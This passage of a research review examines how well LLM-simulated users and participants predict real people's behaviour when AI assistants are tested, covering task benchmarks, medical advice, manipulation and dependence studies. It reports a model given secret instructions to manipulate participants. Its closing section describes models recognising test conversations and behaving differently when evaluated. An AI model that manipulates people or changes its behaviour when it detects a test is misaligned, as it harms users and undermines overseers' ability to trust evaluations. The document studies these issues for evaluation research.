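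Some of the disagreement came from the simulated judge rather than the simulated user. When GPT-4o rated the real conversations, its ratings for the 27 groups correlated with people's at 0.83 in maths and 0.89 in writing. Simulating the user as well lowered these correlations to 0.77 and 0.70. The drop was small in maths but considerably larger in writing, where people bring their own preferences and material.

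Dou and colleagues then ranked 18 assistants using their best simulators. On writing tasks, 17 of the 18 had average interaction ratings between 8.82 and 9.10. The comparison with real users gives no reason to trust the order of assistants whose scores are that close.

### Later tests of rankings

In a study separate from the τ-bench experiment, *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested rankings of agents on longer projects, such as building a web app or a game. They had six simulators replay the users' side of 351 real sessions, in 23 languages, with nine agents. A language model labelled each later user message, for example as accepting, correcting or rejecting the work. Agents gained points when users accepted their work or ended the session, and lost points when users corrected or rejected it. The researchers compared the resulting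 ranking with one based on about 1,000 other real sessions per agent.

The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's rank correlation, which is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in opposite orders, divided by all pairs. Nine agents make 36 pairs. The simulator from *SimulatorArena* did best, scoring 0.67, with 30 pairs in the right order and 6 reversed. A simulator based on Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.44, with 10 pairs reversed. Even with the best simulator, a developer comparing two of these agents would have picked the wrong one for a sixth of the pairs.

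The evidence from real users is indirect because they did not rate the agents. The same language model labelled the reactions of real and simulated users, so a consistent labelling mistake could affect both rankings in the same way and exaggerate their agreement.

The Sonnet 5 simulator ranked agents less accurately than the one from *SimulatorArena*, although it reproduced real users' behaviour and goals more faithfully. An example from another simulator suggests how a plausible simulated user can still judge agents poorly. The real user had asked for a video channel with a logo and a banner. One agent produced both image files, while another supplied only written prompts for making them in a different program. The simulated user called both results "perfect". A simulator that praises finished and unfinished work equally can't be used to rank the agents that produced it.

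Bias toward one agent threatens a ranking more than generosity toward all of them. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues told a simulated user to excuse one agent's errors and accept its imperfect work. This changed the agents' scores and ranks, but three existing methods for checking simulators failed to detect the bias. The correlation with the reference order fell by only 0.04, since most of the 36 pairs of agents did not include the favoured one. A simulator's ranking could therefore correlate fairly well with the reference order and still be wrong about the one product a developer cares about.

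*Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026) found no sign that a model playing the user favours an assistant built on the same model. It tested four assistants that offer help without being asked, with three different models playing the user in 50 scenarios. Simulated users accepted 49.5% of the Claude assistant's offers when Claude played the user, and about 80% when GPT-5-mini or Qwen did. The four assistants still ranked in the same order with all three models. No people took part, so the three models could agree on this order and still differ from real users.

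### Systems trained on the simulator

Rankings are least reliable when a developer has trained one of the systems on the simulator later used to test it. Li, Lipton and colleagues warned of this in 2016, when they built their cinema-booking simulator. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) tested for this problem with 283 people.

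They started with a small assistant and trained copies of it on simulated conversations, each scored by language models. Only the simulated user differed between copies. One copy talked to a language model instructed to play a user, and another talked to the same model after it had been further trained on messages that real people had written to ChatGPT.

The copy trained with the role-playing user scored higher than the original assistant in conversations with that user. But real people preferred it to the original in only 50.6% of comparisons (±4.2 points), so they showed no detectable preference. They preferred the other copy to the original in 58.1% of comparisons. A developer who relied on the role-playing user would have released the first copy as an improvement.

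Testing with a second simulator revealed part of the problem without human participants. The copy trained with the role-playing user did much worse when tested with the simulator based on real messages, while the other copy also did well with role-playing users it had not been trained with.

Suh and colleagues then compared the two copies on a benchmark of real requests. The copy trained with more realistic messages had its largest advantages in creative writing, role play and editing, where the assistant has to work out what the user wants. There was no clear difference in maths and coding, where success depends more on getting the right answer.

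## Can simulated users be made more faithful?

Researchers can make simulated users write much more like people, but doing so hasn't reliably brought an agent's results with simulated users closer to its results with real people. The methods range from a better prompt, which takes the least work, to a new model trained on hundreds of thousands of real conversations, which takes the most. The methods that work best also need the most human data, even though simulation was meant to reduce the need for it.

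### Telling the model to act like a person

Zhou and colleagues used their findings to write a persona prompt instructing GPT-5-mini to give information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, ask questions, push back and show frustration after errors. GPT-5-mini then played the customer in 50 τ-bench tasks, once with the usual prompt and once with the new one.

| Measure | People | Usual prompt | Persona prompt |
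|---|---|---|---|
| Polite messages | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Share of words in the first two messages | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Messages containing a dash | 1.7% | 59% | 73% |
| Messages with emotional words | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Messages changing approach | 12% | 8% | 6% |
| Calibration error | – | 18 points | 29 points |
| User-Sim Index | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

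The persona prompt brought the simulated customer's politeness and how quickly it gave information closer to the human rates. But it roughly doubled expressions of uncertainty, which had been close to the human rate, and made emotional words rarer even though the prompt called for frustration. Overall, the simulated customer resembled people less and predicted the agent's success rate less accurately.

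This was one prompt for one model, and Zhou and colleagues don't claim that prompting can never work. But their result shows that correcting one habit can make another worse, which a developer would miss without human conversations for comparison.

One possible reason is that models exaggerate written instructions about manner, as Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) found in *RealUserSim*. Many τ-bench tasks describe the customer's mood. When told that it was "extremely distraught", Llama 3 70B added stage directions about sobbing, while GPT-4o just wrote that it was really upset. GPT-5-mini's messages averaged 1,218 characters with such descriptions and 514 without them. A test's difficulty can therefore depend on how much the model playing the customer exaggerates the mood it is given.

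When Zhu and colleagues removed the descriptions, the agent's success rate on retail tasks rose with all six simulators they tried, by 7 points on average, but it barely changed on airline tasks. Exaggeration would explain why the persona prompt produced too much uncertainty, but not why it produced fewer emotional words.

### Profiles taken from real users

Zhu and colleagues tried to limit this exaggeration by showing the model how a real person writes. GPT-4o read the conversation histories of WildChat users and produced 7,275 profiles, each with up to 15 commands and examples from that user's own messages. One command was to use "hmm" or "ahh" to show hesitation, and its examples, one of which began "hmm i think the older people", showed the model how far to take the habit.

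To test the profiles, the researchers had GPT-4o pursue the goals of real users in 600 conversations, with and without each user's profile. Another copy of GPT-4o judged whether the real and simulated users matched on five aspects of behaviour. The profiles raised the match rate from 24.2% to 45.3%. Technical knowledge matched about 93% of the time either way. On the other four aspects, the average rose from about 7% to 33%, so about two-thirds of those comparisons still didn't match.

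In 530 of the 600 cases, the profile was partly based on the conversation used to test it. Zhu and colleagues removed the quoted examples that came from that conversation but kept the commands. The result is therefore better evidence that a profile can recreate a style GPT-4o has already seen than that it can predict how someone will behave next time.

The researchers also assigned profiles at random to simulated customers in τ-bench. The agent's average success rate fell by 3.2 points on airline tasks and 3.5 on retail tasks. They interpret the drop as a sign of a more realistic test, but no people did the same tasks in their study, so some of it could come from the simulator's mistakes.

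Their examples suggest both explanations. In one task, a simulated customer with a terse profile was supposed to cancel two particular bookings but asked the agent to cancel "the reservations as listed", and the agent cancelled four. A real customer could easily be that vague. In another task, a simulated customer with a hesitant profile was supposed to insist on a refund five times and never agree to cancel, but it agreed to cancel at the first attempt. The model had followed the profile instead of the task, so this failure reveals little about how the agent would treat a real customer.

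The profiles also represent some people much better than others. WildChat's users are mostly young and well educated, and only 38 profiles belong to people classed as 55 or over. In the study by Seshadri and colleagues, the agent did worst with speakers of African American Vernacular English in that age group.

### Training a model to play the user

To build UserLM-8b, Naous and colleagues had GPT-4o summarise what the user wanted in each of 343,951 WildChat conversations. They then trained a base model to write the user's next message from that summary and the conversation so far, and to predict when the user would end the conversation. An AI-text detector gave real users' opening messages an average 90% chance of being human-written, compared with 80% for UserLM-8b's and 3% for those GPT-4o wrote when playing a user.

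UserLM-8b also kept to its role better than GPT-4o. When an assistant asked the simulated user to answer the user's own quiz question, UserLM-8b avoided answering 94% of the time, compared with 39% for GPT-4o.

A model trained to imitate a person's wording can still miss what they mean. In *HumanLM*, Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) write that such a model may copy someone's emojis while taking the opposite side in an argument. They trained a model, also called HumanLM, to describe the user's likely beliefs, goals, values, stance, emotions and way of communicating, and used another model to score these descriptions against the person's actual reply. HumanLM reasons about these states before writing a reply. On average, it matched real replies 16.3% better than the best alternative, but its average score was only 13.2%.

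In another test, 111 people each replied to a Reddit post and compared their reply with simulated ones. Of these, 76.6% rated HumanLM's reply at least "quite natural", compared with 72.1% for the model it was trained from, a difference of five people.

Both specialised models did poorly in the τ-bench experiment. UserLM-8b scored 62.0 on the User-Sim Index and HumanLM-opinion scored 46.9, and the agent succeeded less often with them than with people.

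Researchers disagree about whether such lower success rates indicate realism. On 65 maths and programming tasks, Naous and colleagues found that an assistant's score fell from 74.6% to 57.4% when UserLM-8b replaced GPT-4o as the simulated user. They considered the lower score a more realistic estimate, but no people attempted the tasks for comparison. Zhou and colleagues instead blamed the low success rates on τ-bench on the specialised models' trouble with long instructions.

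The evidence favours Zhou and colleagues' explanation, at least for τ-bench. UserLM-8b sometimes opened the conversation as if it were the customer-service agent. It gave 4.8 order numbers or similar identifiers per message, compared with 2.6 for people, so it wasn't making the task harder by withholding details. In the programming and maths tasks, it also added requirements of its own more often than GPT-4o (43.8% vs 1.1%). Real users do this too, but in τ-bench an invented request can change the database and turn a success into a failure.

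Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, compared several simulators with 483 conversations from the human τ-bench experiment. They used a language model to help classify failures as the fault of the agent, the user or the environment. The share blamed on the user differed from the human figure by 54 points for UserLM-8b and by 14 points for a Llama model of about the same size with an ordinary prompt.

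The agent's success rate with UserLM-8b also differed by 39 points from its 61% success rate with people. Zhou and colleagues had found a calibration error of only 14 points for the same simulator, which means the overall success rates in their study differed by at most 14 points. The two studies used different versions of the benchmark, so even a careful measurement of a simulator's error may not carry over to a slightly different test.

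HumanLM-opinion's training was even less relevant. It learned from replies to Reddit posts about personal problems, which involve no order numbers and no task to complete. Its low score is a reason not to use it to simulate airline customers, but it doesn't show that Wu and colleagues' training method would fail with customer-service data.

### Testing the resemblance

One way to test a simulator is to compare whole populations of real and simulated users, as Mehri and colleagues did. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) makes this comparison on eight dimensions, including emotion, knowledge and errors. Another way to test a simulator is to train a classifier to tell human conversations from simulated ones.

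Neither test shows how a simulator will react to a product it has never encountered. *ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026) added a counterfactual check for this, which tests how a simulator behaves when the assistant becomes much worse. People shopped for clothes by chatting with an AI recommender. Without telling them, the researchers randomly assigned some to a helpful recommender and others to one that misread keywords and searched badly. Participants later rated how satisfied and frustrated they had felt at each turn.

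In a post about the study, Meshi and Goldman (2026) report tests of three simulators. One had only a prompt, another received examples of similar human conversations at every turn, and the third was trained on the human transcripts. The two that used human data came closer to people in message length and in how often they accepted recommendations. The classifier still identified nearly all the simulated conversations, including those from the trained simulator.

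For the counterfactual check, the researchers built the simulators using only human conversations with the helpful recommender, then had them talk to the bad one. The prompted simulator stayed polite and patient. The other two showed more frustration and rejected more suggestions, as people had done. This is encouraging for developers, who need to test new versions of a product before anyone has used them. But the bad recommender was still a text-based clothes-shopping assistant, so the check covers only a fairly small change.

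Some measures of realism leave out the consequences of a user's messages. In MIRRORBENCH, Hathidara and colleagues keep the assistant close to a recorded human conversation so that simulated and real users respond in the same context, which makes comparing their wording fairer. But if a simulated user omits an order number that the real user gave, the assistant may carry on as though it had the number, and the score won't show whether the omission would have made the task fail.

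Other measures don't compare simulated users with human conversations. *VISTA* (Lu, Shea and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to check whether a simulated user's messages fit its assigned profile, goal and knowledge. A simulator could score perfectly even if its profile is unrealistic.

### Sounding human and giving valid results

In the airline task, the hesitant customer was supposed to refuse but said "ahh yes please go ahead and cancel it". That reply would pass for human, yet it spoiled the test. A message sounds human mostly because of its wording, but the outcome of a task depends on what the user asks for, reveals and accepts over the whole conversation.

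Kantharuban and Mueller's comparison shows this on a larger scale. It includes PPol, which automatically revises how it generates personas to make simulated users more realistic and varied. It also includes their own method, CUE, which turns a person's conversation into a set of numbers and then into written instructions for a simulator. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between the agent's success rate with each simulator and its rate with people.

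| Model playing the user | Ordinary prompt | PPol | RealUserSim | CUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21 | 45 | 43 | 35 |
| GPT 5.4 Mini | 9 | 22 | 11 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 21 | 34 | 32 | 12 |

PPol's simulated users were much harder for a language-model judge to tell from people than users with the ordinary prompt, but PPol's success-rate errors were larger than the ordinary prompt's with all three models. CUE also produced more natural users than the ordinary prompt, but its success-rate error was clearly smaller than the ordinary prompt's only with Gemini.

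These results come from one agent, and the researchers didn't test whether a simulator with a smaller error would rank several agents more accurately. The results are still strong evidence against choosing a simulator only because its messages sound human.

### Needing people to replace people

In these studies, every method that made simulated users more realistic relied on records of real people. A developer who wants to test a new product without people therefore still needs data from that product's users to build and check a simulator that behaves like them. Public chat logs are plentiful (their users' consent is a separate issue), but they mostly show people talking to general-purpose chatbots rather than using products built for specific tasks, such as changing a flight.

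A new product can also change how people behave, as the bad clothes recommender did, and old conversations may contain no examples of the new behaviour. A developer needs separate human data for building the simulator and for testing it. Zhou and colleagues kept their 451 participants' conversations out of training because a simulator trained on those conversations would have an unfair advantage when compared with them.

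Supporters of simulation can reply that a developer could pay once for a few thousand conversations with real people, then use the resulting simulator to test hundreds of versions of a product. The counterfactual check supports this reply for modest product changes.

Suh and colleagues tested whether an assistant trained with their realistic simulator would also do well with simulated users based on more recent conversations. They built the first simulator from WildChat conversations recorded between April 2023 and May 2024, and a second from later conversations with different assistants. An assistant trained with the first simulator scored 82.8 out of 100 with the second, compared with 76.8 for the best assistant trained with a role-playing simulator.

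People also preferred the assistant trained on the older conversations, so the old data still helped improve a new assistant. But the human study covered only writing tasks, and a simulator can help train an assistant without accurately predicting its success rate. Suh and colleagues also warn that a simulator has to stay realistic as the assistant changes, and suggest retraining it along the way.

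CUE offers more limited support. Kantharuban and Mueller trained it mostly on task-oriented conversations such as customer service, then used it without retraining to simulate people writing documents with an assistant. Its document-quality scores differed from those from the matching human conversations by 2.2 to 3.6 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 4.9 to 6.1 for RealUserSim. Scores for two people doing the same task differed by about 0.9 to 1.5 points. However, CUE was given each person's completed writing conversation before simulating that person, so the test still required human data from the new setting.

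Researchers have also collected more data from people. *Controllable User Simulation* (2026) describes ConvApparel-V2, a second clothes-shopping dataset, for which paid participants followed the original procedure.

A more direct way to test the reply would be to build a simulator from conversations with one product, use it to predict how people will fare with the next, and then recruit people to check the prediction. Kantharuban and Mueller acknowledge that replaying past conversations, as they did, doesn't establish that a simulator can predict future behaviour.

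## Can a simulated person show what an AI system does to people?

A tester can check a flight booking made by an agent, but the results that matter when a chatbot gives medical advice are its effects on the person, such as whether they go to hospital, what they now believe, or how they feel a month later. A simulated participant can only predict these effects, because no person has received the advice. When researchers tested medical chatbots with both people and simulated patients, the simulated patients did far better than the people. Simulations have predicted some survey answers well, and the direction of some experimental effects, but they predict the size of effects much less reliably.

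### Predicting an effect and observing it

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a chatbot's financial advice makes people take more risks. Researchers could randomly assign some people to the chatbot and others to a leaflet, then compare how much each group puts into a risky fund. The chatbot group's average minus the leaflet group's average is an estimate of the effect, E. Because the groups differ only by chance before the advice, this estimate becomes more accurate as more people take part.

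If language models play the participants, the developer still gets two averages and their difference, S. Using S to estimate E gives an error of S − E, which adding simulated participants doesn't reduce. Ten thousand simulated investors could give a very precise but wrong estimate, and measuring its error requires data from people. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* lists treating a model's data as human evidence as one of the six fallacies, but accepts using models to test hypotheses quickly if researchers check the results against human data.

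A simulated test lets a developer observe what the AI system says. That may be enough to find a chatbot that recommends a dangerous dose, regardless of what the listener would have done. A prediction of the system's effect on people may also be enough when mistakes would do little harm, such as when a developer is choosing which five of 50 draft warnings to try on people, but it is weak evidence that a product is harmless.

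### Medical advice

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Oxford, tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about symptoms. The researchers gave 1,298 adults in the UK one or two written scenarios each from a set of ten, such as a student who develops a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had written the scenarios and agreed on the right action, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

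The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and mostly relied on internet search or their own knowledge. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the three models. Finally, they replaced the participants with simulated patients, language models that received a scenario, consulted a chatbot and answered the same questions.

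| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |

People with a chatbot were no better than the control group at choosing an action, and they were worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high.

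The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in 91% to 99% of cases when they received the whole scenario, but in only 66% to 73% of their conversations with people. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that the user's first message left out necessary information in 16 of them. Users later mentioned more symptoms in only seven of those.

Even more was lost after the chatbot gave a correct answer. People named a relevant condition only about half as often as the chatbots mentioned one. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct, and left users to choose between them. The users' final lists were only slightly better, at 38.7% correct. The chatbots were also inconsistent. When two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to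 get emergency care.

The simulated patients missed most of these problems. They named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, while the odds ratio implies that the control group did so less than half the time. A developer who compared the two would have concluded that chatbots help, but real people did worse with chatbots than without them. On the choice of action, the simulated patients scored almost the same as the models did without any patient, so the simulation was probably measuring the models' medical knowledge more than the effect of a conversation.

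Bean and colleagues also checked whether the scenarios that were easy for simulated patients were easy for people. For each chatbot they fitted a line

h = a + b·s

where h is people's accuracy on a scenario and s is the simulated patients' accuracy. If b is 1, a 10-point difference between two scenarios in the simulation predicts a 10-point difference among people. For the choice of action, b was between 0.20 and 0.33. For naming conditions it was between −0.17 and −0.01, which means that the simulated scores had no detectable relationship to the human ones.

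The values for the choice of action are low partly because the simulated patients were so uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of chatbot and scenario, all ten chose correctly or all ten chose wrongly. If every simulated score were 0% or 100% and people's scores ran only from 30% to 60%, b could be no more than 0.3 even if the simulation ranked every scenario correctly. This uniformity can't explain the lack of a relationship for naming conditions, although that result has a wide margin of error because there were only ten scenarios per chatbot.

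The participants weren't ill, so this experiment is also indirect evidence about patients, who know their own symptoms but may be frightened or in pain. The chatbots date from 2024, and current models have much more medical knowledge. Bean and colleagues couldn't say whether better models would help their users more or just widen the gap between a model's knowledge and what people get from it. Their simulated patients were also simple, and a simulator built from real patients' conversations might have come closer.

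### Manipulation

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, is the largest experiment on manipulation. The researchers recruited 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India and measured what they believed and did. They also ran simulated conversations. Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a health supplement with Gemini 3 Pro, which had secret instructions to argue for one side. For some participants, the instructions also called for manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. A control group instead read cards that favoured one side.

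The table gives the share of people who switched sides, among those who had started out leaning the other way.

| Topic | Cards | Model with a secret goal | Model also told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Health supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |

For investments, the odds of switching were 3.4 times as high with the manipulative model as with the cards. The conversations also affected what people did with money. Participants could keep a small bonus or put it into the investment strategy they had chosen, and 62% of those who had talked to the manipulative model invested some of it, compared with 52% of those who had read the cards. (Nobody lost money, and the researchers explained the deception afterwards.)

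Akbulut and colleagues then had language models play the participants in the policy discussions, with different levels of expertise and resistance. Another model judged how often Gemini's replies contained a manipulative tactic. When the instructions called for manipulation, the rate was 30.3% with people and 64.5% with simulated participants. When they didn't, the rates were 8.8% and 22.3%.

A developer who relied on the simulation would therefore have overestimated the model's rate of manipulation by a factor of more than two, though the simulation did show the large difference between the two sets of instructions. The researchers think the rates differed because simulated participants behave differently from real ones. They also note that they could give the model more adversarial instructions in simulation than with people, which may explain some of the gap.

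They didn't report whether the simulated participants changed their minds, so the effect on them can't be compared directly with the effect on real people. The model's behaviour is a poor measure of that effect. When told to manipulate people, the model used manipulative tactics more than three times as often, but the share of people who switched sides on policies and investments did not rise significantly. People also changed their minds less often in conversations that contained appeals to fear or guilt. So even a simulation that reproduced all of Gemini's replies would not have shown how many people Gemini would persuade.

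Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, simulated the person being persuaded. They first had GPT-5 argue with people about claims such as "Social media are making people stupid", and asked them after every message how much they agreed with the claim. About half the people hardly changed their answers, while the rest changed theirs a lot early on and then went partway back.

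The researchers then tried six persuaders on simulated people. Five were leading language models, and the sixth was a program that just repeated that the claim was true, or that it was false. With an ordinary simulated person, the repeating program was the second most persuasive. In one conversation about internet censorship, it raised the simulated person's agreement from 3% to 92%, whereas GPT-5's arguments left it at 3%.

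Moore and colleagues also built a simulated person that stores related beliefs as numbers and updates them according to rules of probability. The repeating program came last of the six persuaders with this version. They didn't test the persuaders on people, so neither result can be compared with a human ranking. But it's hard to believe that repetition would persuade people better than most leading models do. A developer who used the ordinary simulator to train or test a persuasive system could end up rewarding repetition.

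### Emotional dependence

Dependence on a chatbot develops over weeks, so one conversation can't show it. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran two randomised trials with 3,534 adults in the UK. They changed a language model's internal activity to make versions that were more or less relationship-seeking. The warmest versions joked, expressed emotions and claimed to have had personal experiences. In one trial, 2,028 people talked to a single version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people had one conversation and returned a month later.

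In the four-week trial, people who used relationship-seeking versions of the chatbot reported more sadness when their conversations ended than people who used relationship-avoiding versions, by 6.0 points on a 100-point scale. They also found the chatbot more engaging, but the difference fell from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth. Four weeks of use had no discernible benefit for their psychological or social health. People were becoming more attached to the chatbot while enjoying it less, and a study of first impressions would have detected only the enjoyment.

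*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports related effects from five studies with 3,075 people. After three weeks with a chatbot that readily agreed with them, participants were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family, and were less satisfied with their real social interactions.

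*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. The heaviest users showed more loneliness and dependence, but participants chose how long to talk beyond a daily minimum, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. The trial also had no comparison group without a chatbot.

No published study appears to have repeated any of these trials with simulated participants, so nobody knows whether a simulation would have predicted the results. Researchers have instead used simulated users to test how chatbots respond to people at risk. *SimAI* (2026) simulates users, some with delusions, whose psychological state changes during a long conversation. It reports how the chatbots behaved and leaves it to later research to test whether the findings carry over to real conversations.

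*Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) drew on 18 real cases of harm, including suicides, and scripted all of the user's messages in advance. The chatbot's replies therefore can't make the simulated user feel better or worse. This method can show that a chatbot responds badly to someone in danger, which is useful because experimenting on such people could be unethical. But it can't show whether the chatbot helped put them in danger.

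A more responsive simulated user could say after each session how sad it was that the conversation had ended, and a program could tell it that four weeks had passed. The simulated user's answer would still be a prediction of how people feel after four weeks, and researchers would need a trial like Kirk and colleagues' to check it.

### Averages, effects and individuals

How well simulations predict people depends on what a researcher wants to predict. For example, a study might have people rate their trust in doctors from 1 to 7, some of them after using a chatbot. The researcher might want to predict the average rating in each group, the difference between the averages (the treatment effect), or the rating one particular person would give.

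A simulation can get a chatbot's effect right even when its averages are wrong, and more accurate averages don't guarantee a more accurate effect. If the real averages are 3 without the chatbot and 4 with it, simulated averages of 4 and 5 are both wrong but show the correct increase of 1. Simulated averages of 3.5 and 3.5 are each closer to the real values but show no effect.

Huang found something similar when trying to correct GPT-6 Luna's objections to an assistant. Showing the model examples of real users' replies brought its overall rate of objections closer to theirs, but it still objected about equally often whether the assistant challenged or endorsed the user's belief. Huang also cites a more encouraging 2026 study, in which changes in an AI system affected people and simulated copies of them in similar ways.

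An effect seen in people can even reverse with simulated participants. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) examines how people talk to an AI assistant about the board game Othello and how well they then play without its help. Simulated participants given examples of human messages closely matched people's style, with a similarity score of 0.97. But the assistant was less likely to tell people the correct answer when they thought aloud, and more likely to tell simulated participants when they did. That difference could mislead a developer studying how an assistant affects learning.

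*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that a model can predict individuals. An AI interviewer spoke with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and views on society. The participants also answered the General Social Survey, a long-running national questionnaire, and repeated it two weeks later. In the revised version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 received information about each person and predicted survey answers it had not seen.

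| Basis for the prediction | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The most common answer to each question | 59.3% |
| The person's demographic description | 60.4% |
| The person's interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

People matched their own earlier answers only 79.5% of the time, so we can hardly expect a simulation to do better. An earlier version of the study became known for an accuracy of 85%, which was the simulation's accuracy divided by people's own consistency. Giving everyone the most common answer would be right 59.3% of the time, which is about 75% on that scale (59.3 / 79.5). It is more informative to measure how much of the gap between 59.3% and 79.5% the simulation closed. With interviews and surveys, it was 72.8% accurate and closed about two-thirds of the gap, or (72.8 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3). With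 only a demographic description, the usual kind of persona prompt, it closed about 5%.

The interviews and surveys did not help predict what people did in economic games with real money. The simulations were no more accurate than guessing that everyone would make the average choice.

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports much weaker results from "digital twins", which are simulations of particular individuals. Each twin had that person's answers to more than 500 questions. The researchers invited the same people to 19 new studies, on subjects such as hiring algorithms and luxury goods, and compared 1,784 of them with their twins on 164 outcomes.

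The average correlation between people's answers and those of their simulated twins was only 0.20. The twins' answers were 74.8% accurate, measured by their distance from the person's answer on each scale. A model with no information about the person was 73.4% accurate, and random answers were 62.9% accurate.

Correlation and accuracy can improve separately. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people who rate their lack of control over their lives as 2 and 4 out of 7. If their twins answer 3 and 3, each is one point off. If the twins answer 3 and 5, each is still one point off, but their answers now rank the two people correctly.

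The twins also had plenty of information about each person, so the amount can't explain why Park and colleagues got so much better results. Its relevance to the questions probably matters more. The interviews directly answered about one in ten of the survey questions that Park and colleagues scored, and gave some basis for inferring the answers to another four in ten. Peng and colleagues chose less familiar topics. Park and colleagues also used a newer model, although replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro did not improve the twins.

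The twins were not much better at predicting a group's average. Their averages differed from people's by 0.35 standard deviations, which Peng and colleagues say is about as accurate as asking ten people. For many questions about the general public, researchers could easily ask ten people instead.

The evidence suggests that simulations are better at predicting which treatment effects are large than how large they are. Park and colleagues repeated five published experiments with both people and simulations. The sizes of the simulated and human effects correlated at 0.92 across the five experiments, but the simulated effects were typically 4.9 times too large. When the simulations were given only demographic descriptions, the effects were 8.2 times too large. In one experiment, people showed no significant effect, but the simulations based on demographic descriptions did.

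Researchers who relied on a simulation that exaggerated effects would plan studies that were much too small. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations, they need roughly 16 / d² people in each group, which is 400 if the true effect is 0.2. If the simulation showed an effect 4.9 times its true size, they would recruit only 17 people per group, and a study of that size would usually miss the effect.

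Models trained on human data can do somewhat better. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a small model that correctly predicted the direction of 84.3% of differences between groups in opinion surveys, where guessing would get about half right. These surveys came from the same families as those in its training data. The paper also cites a model that matched the spread of answers in unfamiliar studies 26% better after it was trained on people's responses to experiments.

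### Studies the model has already read

A language model may predict a published experiment correctly because the results were in its training data. Peng and colleagues tested this with the default effect, people's tendency to keep a preselected option. The simulated twins showed a strong default effect in a classic version of the experiment, but not in a new one.

Park and colleagues used five published experiments, so some of the 0.92 correlation may come from results the model memorized in training. Their predictions of individual survey answers are less open to this objection, because these people's answers couldn't have been in the training data.

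Removing familiar studies solves only part of the problem. In the blog post on validating language models as study participants, Jessica warns that even small errors can distort a result if they are related to what a researcher is studying. For example, a simulator may be more accurate for some kinds of people, or for situations that resemble its training data. Many effects in behavioural research are small, so a slight bias could hide a real effect or create a false one. Success on earlier experiments therefore doesn't show that a simulator will be right about the next one. As with simulated users, a stronger check is to record the prediction first and then run the new experiment with people.

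## Can the system under test tell that its user is simulated?

Leading AI models can usually tell a test conversation from a real one when asked, and during audits with simulated users they sometimes remark on it unprompted. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. Because of it, a simulated user who asks exactly what a real person would ask could still get a different answer. It is less clear how often current models behave differently because they recognise a test, since some experiments found a large effect and others found no significant one.

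A simulated user's wording can reveal a test because it tends to be more polite and forthcoming than a person's. The situation can also reveal it, because a test of misconduct needs an opportunity for misconduct. The first few messages may establish that the target has confidential files, a motive to leak them and nobody watching.

Suppose a target fails in 10% of the conversations it takes to be real and 2% of those it takes to be tests. It recognises 80% of test conversations and mistakes 5% of real ones for tests. Its failure rate is then 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6% in testing, but 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 2 = 9.6% in real use. The general formula for the gap is

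(r − q) × (f − g)

where r is the share of test conversations that the target takes to be tests, q is the share of real ones it takes to be tests, f is its failure rate when it believes a conversation is real, and g is its failure rate when it believes it is in a test. Recognition distorts the result only if r differs from q and f differs from g. If the target behaves worse in tests, because it believes nothing there has consequences, g exceeds f and the measured rate is too high.

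### Recognising a test

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, collected 413 test conversations and 333 from real use, including coding sessions and chats that people had shared. They asked 12 models up to five questions about each conversation, such as whether a subtly wrong answer would have hurt anyone. A conversation's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

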